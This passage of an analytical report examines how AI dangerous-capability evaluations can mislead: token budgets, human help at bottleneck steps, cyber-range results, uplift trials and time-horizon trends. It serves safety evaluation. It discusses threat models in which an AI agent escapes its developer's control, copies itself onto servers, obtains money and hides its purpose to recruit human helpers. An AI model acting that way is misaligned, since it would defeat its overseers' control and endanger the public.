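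The table shows how much the average score rose when McFadyen and colleagues exceeded the budgets that other evaluators usually allow. For the two software tests, where usual budgets vary, the baseline is the largest usual budget.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
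| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on software are small because most of the improvement comes before the budgets at which the table begins. This is consistent with AISI's July post, which reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same two software tests by about 25%. An evaluator who allows only 1 million tokens therefore misses most of the improvement, which a budget of 16 million would capture. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the team used only twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models.

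Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues found that they did so mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. Savings in tokens were smaller and less regular.

### The longest tasks run out first

AISI also compared the number of tokens agents need with the time a skilled person would take. For each of 211 METR software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks, it used the successful run with the fewest tokens, regardless of which agent produced it. Token use rose roughly in proportion to human working time. As a rough guide, AISI says a one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions.

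A fixed cap on tokens cuts off the longest tasks first, while shorter ones still get a full attempt. One of AISI's cyber ranges, a simulated company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

However, individual models can do much better than this rough guide suggests. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, GPT-5.5 had only 2.5 million tokens per task but solved five of the six cyber tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, succeeding on every attempt. It also solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap, so the limited budget had caused its earlier failures on that task.

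Token caps lower success rates most on long tasks, so they also distort time horizons. AISI estimated that the most advanced models complete cyber tasks of about 2 hours 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is less certain because the longest task in AISI's suite in May was 12 hours, so the estimate appears to extend beyond anything the models attempted. AISI also said in May that success rates without the cap were too high for it to calculate a horizon, and that it kept the cap so that it could compare models over time. But the finding that horizons lengthen with a larger budget is well supported. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes separate tests by Lyptus Research, in which GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon at 50% success rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when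 the budget increased from 2 million to 10 million tokens.

The token budget also affects how fast models seem to improve. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a small budget hides more of their ability. For models released in the year before July 2026, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. An evaluator who uses the smaller budget may underestimate what the current model can do and overestimate how long it will take for a successor to pass the step it failed.

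High token use can mean that an agent is struggling or just that its task is long, a distinction drawn in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. A longer task takes more work for a person too, whereas a struggling agent spends more and more relative to what a person would cost. Redwood Research expects agents' costs to rise in step with human costs up to a certain task length and then much faster, though it drew its curves with invented data. Comparing the two costs helps an evaluator set a budget. If an agent hits the cap after spending a few dollars on work that would take an expert 20 hours, a real user would have good reason to let it continue.

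### Steps with quick and slow feedback

On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and help little where feedback is weak or missing. Results on Humanity's Last Exam give some support for this. McFadyen and colleagues found that resubmitting answers on that benchmark added 25 points when agents learned whether each answer was right and 9 points when they did not. Feedback made no significant difference on TerminalBench or FrontierMath, possibly because agents with a command line can test much of their work themselves.

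Even good feedback does not guarantee progress. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) tested whether agents could find faults in the rules that business software enforces. Of its 160 runs with larger budgets, 8 succeeded, 131 failed and 21 were blocked. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol spent $13.18 over 238 turns on broad guessing and submitted nothing. It never worked out which permission rule mattered, and further guessing would probably have cost more without bringing it closer to finding the fault.

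AISI's budget studies did not test sign-ups, payments or identity checks, so judgement is needed to decide how far their results apply to such steps. These steps differ widely in what an agent learns from a failed attempt.

| Step | What the agent finds out after a try | Likely benefit of more tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Installing software on a server | An error message within seconds | Large |
| Filling in a sign-up form | A quick rejection, often without a reason | Moderate, unless the provider blocks further tries |
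| Passing an identity check | A refusal, sometimes after a person has reviewed it | Small |
| Getting a reply from a supplier | Nothing for days | Almost none |

An agent trying to keep a server running can find out within minutes whether its software restarts after a crash, but it may take weeks to find out that a payment will fail or that the provider will object to how it uses the machine. A test that ends the same afternoon therefore leaves the slow part of this step untested, even if the agent has a huge token budget.

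The AI Village agents' search for a venue was mostly slow, and a larger token budget would not have gotten them a reply from the library. A larger budget is less likely to fix a failure at a step like this, which depends on someone else responding, than a failure to configure a server.

### Curves that rise and curves that are flat

If an agent's score is still rising at the largest computing budget tested, the score is only a lower bound on what the agent can do, and failures at that budget are weak evidence of inability. If the score has stayed flat over a wide range of budgets, a larger budget of the same kind probably won't help, and the failures are stronger evidence of inability.

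McFadyen and colleagues needed a rule for telling the two apart. They compared the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

growth at the cap = (score at cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and anything below one point counts as a plateau. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a curve is considered flat if the last doubling of the budget added less than 0.3 points. By this rule, all ten models tested on AISI's narrow cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, as were all six on TerminalBench at 10 million. In a small test, such as one with twelve FrontierMath problems and ten attempts at each, a single late success adds 0.8 points and turns a flat curve into a rising one.

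A flat curve can also have several causes. On AISI's 20-hour range, two of the five models' curves flattened, the oldest apparently because the model had reached the limit of its ability and the newest because it had already completed most of the steps. Other plateaus result from the test setup. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8's score on a set of hacking challenges rose from 55.6% to 74.4% when it could spend more than $0.80 per task. DeepSeek v4 Pro hardly improved, but its runs had a low spending limit from the start, so the data included almost no expensive attempts that could have shown a gain. Time limits, turn limits and poor compaction can also flatten a curve.

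A success curve that is flat at zero is the hardest case for a safety argument, because every curve is flat before the first success. If an evaluator had capped the 20-hour range at 10 million tokens and recorded only complete successes, every model's curve would have been flat and looked like a plateau. Counting completed steps would have shown that some models were still advancing. Evaluators therefore need partial scores or transcripts to tell whether an agent that has never passed a bottleneck step was getting closer.

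*CryptanalysisBench* (2026) gave agents encryption schemes with known weaknesses. On most of the tasks they failed, the agents had found the right weakness before the budget ran out but had not turned it into a working solution. Some might have finished with more time. Others had started a calculation too large to complete, and a somewhat larger budget would not have helped unless they changed their method.

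### Setting a minimum informative budget

AISI is working to define *minimum informative budgets* by raising the budget until further increases no longer let the model solve harder tasks. Failures at smaller budgets may only show that the evaluator stopped too early. For instance, ten failures at 2 million tokens put an upper bound on the agent's success rate at that budget, but not at 50 million tokens.

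AISI has not yet published such budgets for particular tasks, and a single figure would soon be out of date. Newer models keep improving at budgets where older ones had levelled off, so evaluators have to repeat the check for each model. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff already do something similar, checking after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens. But METR also notes that a plateau score has no clear meaning if scores never level off as the budget grows. The evaluator can then only choose a level of spending, justify it, and limit the claim that the model can't do the task to people who spend no more than that.

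Individual runs are affordable. AISI's cyber runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60. The expense comes from running many tasks many times, and by August some evaluations needed hundreds of millions of tokens. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough. In trials on public benchmarks, the tool eliminated 57% to 97% of the planned runs. It requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because one rare success may be the most important result in a test of dangerous capabilities.

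AISI and Irregular also suggest looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is high at small budgets because few attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for someone who wants good value. It is less suitable for a safety argument, because an attacker who needs to succeed only once may be willing to spend much more.

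The realistic budget depends on the attacker. According to lecture slides from Stanford's CS224R course (2026), a typical safety evaluation costs under $100, while a dedicated state actor could easily spend $10 million. AISI's runs of up to 100 million tokens on the 20-hour range cost roughly $80 each, so $10 million would buy about 125,000 such runs. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 conference talk, Brown proposes that developers' safety frameworks account for realistic spending on this scale. AISI points out that as prices per token fall, people with less money can get the same capability, so what only a state can realistically afford today may become affordable to others.

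## Studies of people helping at the step the agent cannot do

The premise that nobody will do the missing step for the agent is more plausible for some threats than for others. An agent acting alone, such as one that has escaped its developer's control and is trying to pay for servers, may be stopped by a bank's identity check, since it has no passport and a larger budget cannot give it one. A criminal using the same agent can pass the check in person with their own passport.

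AISI excluded cases with human helpers from its conclusion about RepliBench's identity check. In AISI's tests from the third quarter of 2025, the leading models still struggled to install copies of themselves on new machines and keep access to them. A person with a rented server and some technical knowledge could do much of that for the agent, so these failures are also mainly evidence about agents acting alone.

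Many tests include some human help, such as the supplied credentials and edited-out refusals in the 2023 tests of replication. An agent that fails with this help would presumably also fail without it, so its failure is evidence about both the threat from an agent acting alone and the threat from an agent with a human helper. But the agent in the phishing test stalled at a web-hosting sign-up that a person could have completed for it, so its failure was evidence only about an agent acting alone. An evaluator who combines both kinds of failure in one score can't tell which threat the score is about.

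### Hints and partial solutions

The simplest way to measure the effect of help is to run the same task with and without it. This avoids having to convert an expert's help into a probability, which is the main difficulty of expert best-of-N. Researchers have made this comparison in three cybersecurity tests.

*Cybench* (2024) contains 40 hacking challenges from professional competitions. In the guided runs, the agent answers a series of questions that lead towards the solution, such as which file contains the flaw. OpenAI's July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent describes tests on two simulated networks, the larger of which imitated a small online shop. The agent always received the goal and a login key, and in some runs it also received a rough plan or part of a working program. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses 15 real web applications and eight simulated company networks.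 The hints for the web applications range from which pages have a flaw to what kind of flaw it is.

| Test | Agent | Success without hints | Success with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% |
| Hacking challenges, 2024 | GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| Hacking challenges, 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% |
| Two simulated networks, 2025 | ChatGPT agent | None | None |
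| Web applications, 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex | 16.1% | 33.0% |
| Company networks, 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex | 31.7% | 46.3% |

The 2024 results are weak evidence either way. Guidance raised the average success rate of the study's eight models only from 9.7% to 10.9%, and three models did worse with it. Each agent had one attempt per task, and each task was worth 2.5 percentage points, so luck could explain most of the changes. With a more flexible command line and three attempts per task, guidance raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 20.0% to 27.5%. The hardest task it solved without guidance had taken the fastest human team 11 minutes, but with guidance it solved one that had taken the fastest team just over two hours. These models are long out of date. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the best scores without guidance rose from 10% in early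 2024 to 82% in November 2025.

The results for ChatGPT agent show more clearly how help with one step can leave an agent stuck at a later one. On the simulated shop, the agent without help found two of the servers but rarely got further. With a rough plan, it reliably found the login page and the password, then stalled because it could not find a way to run its own code on the web server. With part of a working program, it completed both networks with high accuracy. An evaluator who tried only the rough plan would have concluded that human help did not change the outcome.

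However, a rough plan takes much less skill to write than a working program. Anyone who can write the missing part of an attack program may hardly need the agent, so ChatGPT agent's success with the partial program doesn't show that a novice could have used it to attack a real shop. But once one skilled person has written such a program, others can copy it.

GPT-5.5's success rate on web applications doubled with more concrete hints, so many of its failures had come from not knowing where or how to look. It still failed two thirds of those tasks with the hints, so finding the weakness was not the only obstacle. Some attackers will already have this kind of information. A former employee, for example, may know how a company's network is laid out.

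None of these tests offered the agent an account, a phone number or a signature. Most people could provide these more easily than a hint about a software flaw, so the experiments measure the effect of expert help much better than the effect of ordinary help.

### Parts and wholes in the laboratory

In an *uplift study*, researchers give some people access to AI and compare their results with those of people using only their existing tools. The safety argument depends on whether people and models together complete tasks that neither would complete alone.

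In one study, AISI asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for a laboratory procedure. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used AI models as for those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the increase in the success rate depends on the internet group's rate. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the AI group's rate would be 54%, and if 50% had succeeded, it would be 82%.

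Graders judge a protocol feasible if no essential part is missing, but strong results on paper can be a poor guide to whether someone can carry it out. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties in early 2025, but it remained unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a randomised trial run by Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. Earlier public studies of hands-on work had been short or had ten participants at most. This one had 153 participants with very little laboratory experience, who attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic,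 Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, while the other half could use only the internet. Both groups worked on five tasks that together simulated the work of producing a virus, three of which formed the core of the workflow.

Four of the 77 people with access to models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 people without access (6.6%). The models still seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked across four of the tasks.

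Help with individual steps therefore did not lead to completion of the whole task, partly because growing cells was not the bottleneck. More than half of the participants managed it without AI. If the tasks were independent, raising success at that step from 55% to 69% would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 8.2%, or roughly one more person in a group of 77. At a harder step, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Participants who used the models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate as those who did not.

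The trial also had too few successes to rule out a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have more than doubled the completion rate or cut it by three quarters.

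Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, suggest that researchers can better interpret such a result by deciding in advance how large an uplift would be worrying, for example fivefold, and then testing whether the data exclude it. Active Site's data exclude a fivefold increase in completion, although they cannot show that there was no increase. This gives some support to the claim that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks.

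It is hard to judge how far that support extends. The trial was easier than a real attempt in that participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials elsewhere or join the parts into one project. It was harder in that they could not ask another person for help, worked only during the sessions, and often made little use of the models' abilities. For instance, 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real-world effect.

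AISI, by contrast, reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed, but it gives no figures. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between model use and success in the cell task. Even where a link exists, it may only mean that people who persist with a task also keep asking questions.

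### People with chatbots, and agents with people

RAND, an American research institute, ran a similar trial on cyberattacks for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). RAND gave 157 people, from novices to people with technical backgrounds, three chains of hacking challenges and let half of the participants use AI models. Access to the models generally had no statistically significant effect on whether participants completed a whole chain, and almost nobody in either group completed the harder chains.

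As in the laboratory, novices gained the most at the beginning. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised their completion rate by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points for technical participants. The gain was largest on the first questions. Aguirre and colleagues call it "onboarding" uplift because the models gave people some basic skills or the motivation to continue. Refusals may have reduced the effect. Half of the participants with AI access had a request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups.

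RAND published this trial on 28 May 2026, and an evaluator could have cited it as evidence that such people could not complete the harder chains. Four weeks later, RAND published *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, in which Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running newer models. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, whereas the human participants had had eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real knowledge of hacking, and otherwise intervened only when a program hung.

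The second study used newer models and ran them as agents instead of having them answer questions in a chat, so it can't show how much either change contributed. The simulated targets also had no defenders who might have noticed the attack. But in this study the agent did the work and the person's contribution required no expertise, whereas in the first study people did the work and models advised them.

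Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every uplift study test people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. They measure uplift by dividing the performance of people with AI by that of people alone. To see whether the combination adds anything, they divide its performance by that of people alone or AI alone, whichever is better. Low uplift can mean that the model is weak or that people used a strong model badly, and only a test of the AI alone can separate these explanations. If the 2025 trial had included agents working alone, RAND might have seen how much the use of chatbots limited the results.

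The ratio also has a drawback when successes are rare. If nobody succeeds without AI, a single success with it makes the uplift infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite uplift as a warning that the model has made something newly possible, and say it warrants the highest level of scrutiny. But in a small trial, the difference between one success and none may be luck, so evaluators should report the counts as well as the ratio.

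### From one step to a group's chance of success

Trials take months, and by the time they end, newer models are available. Some researchers therefore ask experts to estimate how a model's abilities would change a human group's chance of completing a step.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, studied one step of a criminal group's attack on a large company, in which the group has to create malicious software and get it working on the company's systems. Forecasters in another study had put the chance of success without AI at 25%. Murray and colleagues showed cybersecurity experts five tasks from Cybench, in order of difficulty. For each task, the experts imagined that the criminals had a model that could solve that task but nothing harder. They estimated the group's chance of success with that model,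 discussed their estimates with others and revised them.

| The group's help from AI | Estimated chance of completing the step |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Models available at the time | 30–35% |
| A model that can solve even the hardest tasks | 40–65% |

If the other steps stay the same, the group's chance of completing the whole attack rises in the same proportion, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 with the models of the time and 1.6 to 2.6 with the stronger model. The group already succeeds at this step a quarter of the time, so even a model that made success at it certain could only quadruple the group's chance of completing the attack. An agent that gets through its bottleneck step 2% of the time could become up to fifty times as likely to complete its task if that step were made reliable. A step that is decisive for an agent acting alone can therefore be only a modest obstacle for a group with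 its own skills.

The estimates are shaky. Only seven experts answered every question, and Murray and colleagues excluded two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The experts worked in two groups, which disagreed. For a task that had taken the fastest human team 42 minutes, the revised estimates were 35% to 45% in one group and 27% or 28% in the other. The more worried group thought a capable model would greatly help the many criminals who have limited technical skills. The other group argued that real attacks involve many interconnected problems, which isolated challenges leave out, and that using a model effectively is a rare skill.

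This disagreement is again about whether help with parts of a task leads to completing the whole task. The laboratory trial gives some reason to be cautious about high estimates. In a related survey, biology experts and forecasters with strong records had predicted completion rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. Both predictions were far too high, and so was the predicted difference between the groups.

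A step's success rate is also only one part of the risk. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, combine four quantities: the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt gets through all the steps, and the damage if it does. If a model makes each attempt 1.2 times as likely to succeed and doubles the number of people who try, the expected number of successful attacks is 2.4 times as high. The extra people have the larger effect, and a test of a single step cannot measure it. Novices' gains on the first questions in RAND's trial suggest that this effect could matter.

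Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated that current AI increased the risk in seven. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Nine human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, and the project relied on language models simulating experts to produce estimates at scale. The human experts disagreed much more about the numbers of attackers and attempts than about the chances of success.

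Uplift in a laboratory may also increase harm by a smaller factor. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of Active Site's trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### How much of a barrier people are

A defender of the original argument can reply that needing a person is a serious limitation. People are scarce and can be held accountable, and they can refuse, make mistakes or go to the police. They are also slow, so an agent that has to wait for them cannot work at the speed of a computer.

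For skilled physical work, the evidence supports this reply. Active Site paid its 153 participants and gave them a laboratory, and half of them could use some of the best AI models available. Only nine participants completed the core tasks, and 25 dropped out or missed too many sessions. A plan that needs weeks of careful work from a novice is still limited by that work, even if an AI model can answer every question the novice asks.

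The reply is much weaker when the help is brief and requires no skill. Anyone can restart a program that has hung, and most adults can pass an identity check. Its strength then depends on how often the agent needs the help. A single helper is enough if one account can pay for a thousand servers. But if every server needs an account in a different name, the agent needs a thousand people or a supply of false identities, and somebody is more likely to notice as the operation grows.

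How well accountability deters helpers also depends on who they are. An identity check links an account to a person, which may deter somebody who knows what the account is for and fears being caught. It will do less to deter a criminal with false papers or a government agency, and nothing to deter a helper who thinks the purpose is innocent. The bystander who offered to phone the library for the AI Village's agents had no reason to refuse, nor did the organiser who signed their rental agreement a year later. These cases show that agents can find willing helpers for a harmless event, but not that people would help with a crime. An agent that hid its purpose might still get the same kind of help. In RepliBench, models had some success in persuading simulated people to give them money, so an agent that starts without human help may be able to recruit it.

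Evaluators could test the premise more directly by letting a volunteer do only the step at which the agent fails, then measuring how far the agent gets. The volunteer's skill and working time would show how scarce such help is. OpenAI's runs with a partial program come close to this design, but the help there was expert code. For an identity check or a telephone call, the volunteer would need only a few minutes.

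## How quickly the failed steps were mastered in later models

An agent may also get past a failed step without help once its developer produces a better model. Evaluators can measure how long that takes by giving successive models the same test. AISI's cyber ranges provide one of the most detailed records, because each range is a single long attack on a simulated network and AISI counts the steps an agent completes.

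### Three cyber ranges

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network and has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system and has seven steps. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per attempt, average progress on the company range rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best single run completed 22 steps. On the industrial range, the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run completed more than three.

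Counting steps makes the best run look closer to finishing than it was. The agent completed 69% of the steps in the company range, but a human expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and about 14 for the whole range, so it had done only about 43% of the work. These estimates are rough, and AISI later put the whole range at 20 hours.

The average number of steps completed on the company range had risen by 0.45 a month. In February, an evaluator could have estimated from the averages that an average run would reach the end in about four years if the average kept rising by the same amount each month, or in about one year if it kept rising by the same percentage. The first complete runs came two months later. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that this Anthropic model finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

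Mythos Preview's budget of 100 million tokens per attempt explains part of the difference, but it cannot explain all of it, since Opus 4.6 had the same budget, averaged 16 steps and never finished. The averages are also misleading because an agent's best runs can complete the task while its average run falls well short. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps across ten attempts, including its three successes, so the other seven averaged about 18.

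Small gains at each step can also compound into a large gain in how often an agent completes the whole task. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, an agent with a 90% chance at each would finish 3% of its attempts. At 96% it would finish 27%, and at 98% it would finish 52%. A model that is only slightly more reliable at each step can therefore regularly finish a task that its predecessor had never finished.

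Mythos Preview failed the industrial range in April, getting stuck in the sections made up of ordinary computer systems. AISI noted that this did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial controls, the range's main subject. In the terms of the *OSWorld 2.0* failure analysis, the agent's skill with industrial controls was largely untested, so it would have been a mistake to cite the result as evidence that the model could not attack them.

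This result was also soon outdated. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (a later version of the same model) finished the industrial range in 3 of 10 attempts and the company range in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the company range in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that later versions of one model can change its estimate of what the best systems can do, so a negative result may become outdated even if no model with a new name has been released.

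Chance may account for some of the change between April and May. If AISI made ten attempts at the industrial range in April, as it did at the company range, an agent with a true success rate of 15% would have failed all ten about one time in five. The difference between 3 and 6 successes on the company range is also small enough to be chance. But this would not help a safety argument, because if the April version could already finish the industrial range occasionally, the conclusion that it couldn't was wrong even in April.

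AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity agency. The hardest, "Zero Energy", has stronger security controls, and AISI did not plant a route through it. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra.

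No model succeeded only some of the time on this range. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.6, which always failed, in July, and the one for GPT-6 Astra, which always succeeded, about two months later, in September. AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

### How long other failures lasted

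AISI has repeated several other tests since 2023. Its "apprentice-level" cyber tasks require less than a year of human experience, and its "expert-level" tasks typically require more than ten years.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial range | No complete run, April 2026 | 3 of 10 runs, May 2026 | 1 month |
| Company range | No complete run, February 2026 | 3 of 10 runs, April 2026 | 2 months |
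| Zero Energy | No complete run, model of July 2026 | Every completed run, model of September 2026 | 2 months |
| Expert-level cyber tasks | None solved before April 2025 | 73%, April 2026 | 1 year |
| Software tasks of an hour or more | Under 5%, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 | About 1½ years |
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9%, late 2023 | 50%, 2025 | About 2 years |
| Parts of replication | Under 5%, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 | About 2½ years |

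The times are not directly comparable, because those for the three ranges start at the last failure before the first success, while most of the others start when models could hardly do the tasks. The time for the company range would be 20 months instead of two if it were counted from GPT-4o in August 2024.

An evaluator who saw GPT-4o complete fewer than two of the 32 steps could have concluded that such models could not finish the range, and this would have held for its successors for more than a year and a half. The same conclusion about Opus 4.6, which got halfway with a large budget, would have held for two months. These results support the idea of a margin of safety in *Safety Cases*, but they also suggest that a margin measured in completed steps can disappear much faster than expected.

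The replication figures come from 11 of RepliBench's 20 task families. In AISI's data, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on these tasks, and two models exceeded 60% by the summer of 2025. By the third quarter of 2025, the leading models did best on the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and the bottleneck was now installing copies and keeping access to the machines. Obtaining a server, the step where METR's phishing agent had stalled in 2023, had become one of the easier parts, at least in simulation.

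An agent that scores 60% on the parts can have a much lower success rate on the full replication task. If it had a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. AISI adds that its tasks are simplified versions of the real actions, and it judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

These results all concern the best models available, but some people can use only models with public weights. AISI cites outside estimates that such models were four to eight months behind in 2025. A finding that no public-weight model can complete a step should therefore hold for about that much longer than the same finding about the best closed models. Once a public-weight model that can complete the step is released, nobody can withdraw it.

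### From task length to a doubling time

A range is either finished or not, which makes it hard to see how fast models are approaching the end. Time horizons are an attempt to measure progress on one continuous scale. Evaluators time people on a set of tasks, or ask experts to estimate the times, and then run a model on the same tasks. They fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task. In its simplest form,

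P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

For example, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's results for GPT-5 of a 2-hour-17-minute horizon at 50% success and a 25-minute horizon at 80%. These two points give a *b* of about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would complete 26% of tasks that take a person eight hours. Its success rate would fall to 1% only for tasks of about 640 hours, or 16 working weeks. That figure lies far outside the data and is useless as a prediction, but it illustrates how slowly success declines beyond the 50% horizon. An agent can still complete many tasks longer than that horizon, which is commonly misread as a limit. A safety argument usually needs a success rate near zero, and time horizons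 were not designed to find the task length at which that occurs.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months, or growing by a factor of 2.8 a year. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9 a year, measured at an 80% success rate with 2.5 million tokens per task. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI did not know whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

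The revision greatly changes how long a negative result should last. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could complete 16-minute cyber tasks with 80% success. That horizon would have to double 4.9 times to reach eight hours, which would take 39 months at the slower rate and 23 at the faster one. But Mythos Preview, announced just over six months after Sonnet 4.5, completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, with the same token cap. Other models may have been ahead of Sonnet 4.5 when it was released, which would shorten the expected wait, and six tasks are a small sample. AISI also warned that its curve was neither a forecast nor a fixed law.

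The estimates have other weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its cyber tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Its longest task takes 12 hours, so the suite cannot measure where the newest models begin to fail. The trend also depends on only a few models, although the doubling time calculated without Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of the remaining models was left out.

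METR's results for software are similar. From METR's data, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. A new set of tasks can evidently change the estimated doubling time by about a fifth. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set in January, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones, its estimate for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The intervals around the two estimates overlap, so chance could explain the change.

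METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known and averages only the successful attempts. An independent analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for errors in these times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This difference is expected on a logarithmic scale, where doubling every human time would double every horizon but leave the time between doublings unchanged. The trend could still be wrong if METR tended to recruit stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

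The same proportional increase in human time may also add more difficulty for a model at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An evaluator who extrapolates from a period when models' horizons were growing through the 2-to-30-minute range may expect the next failures to disappear sooner than they will.

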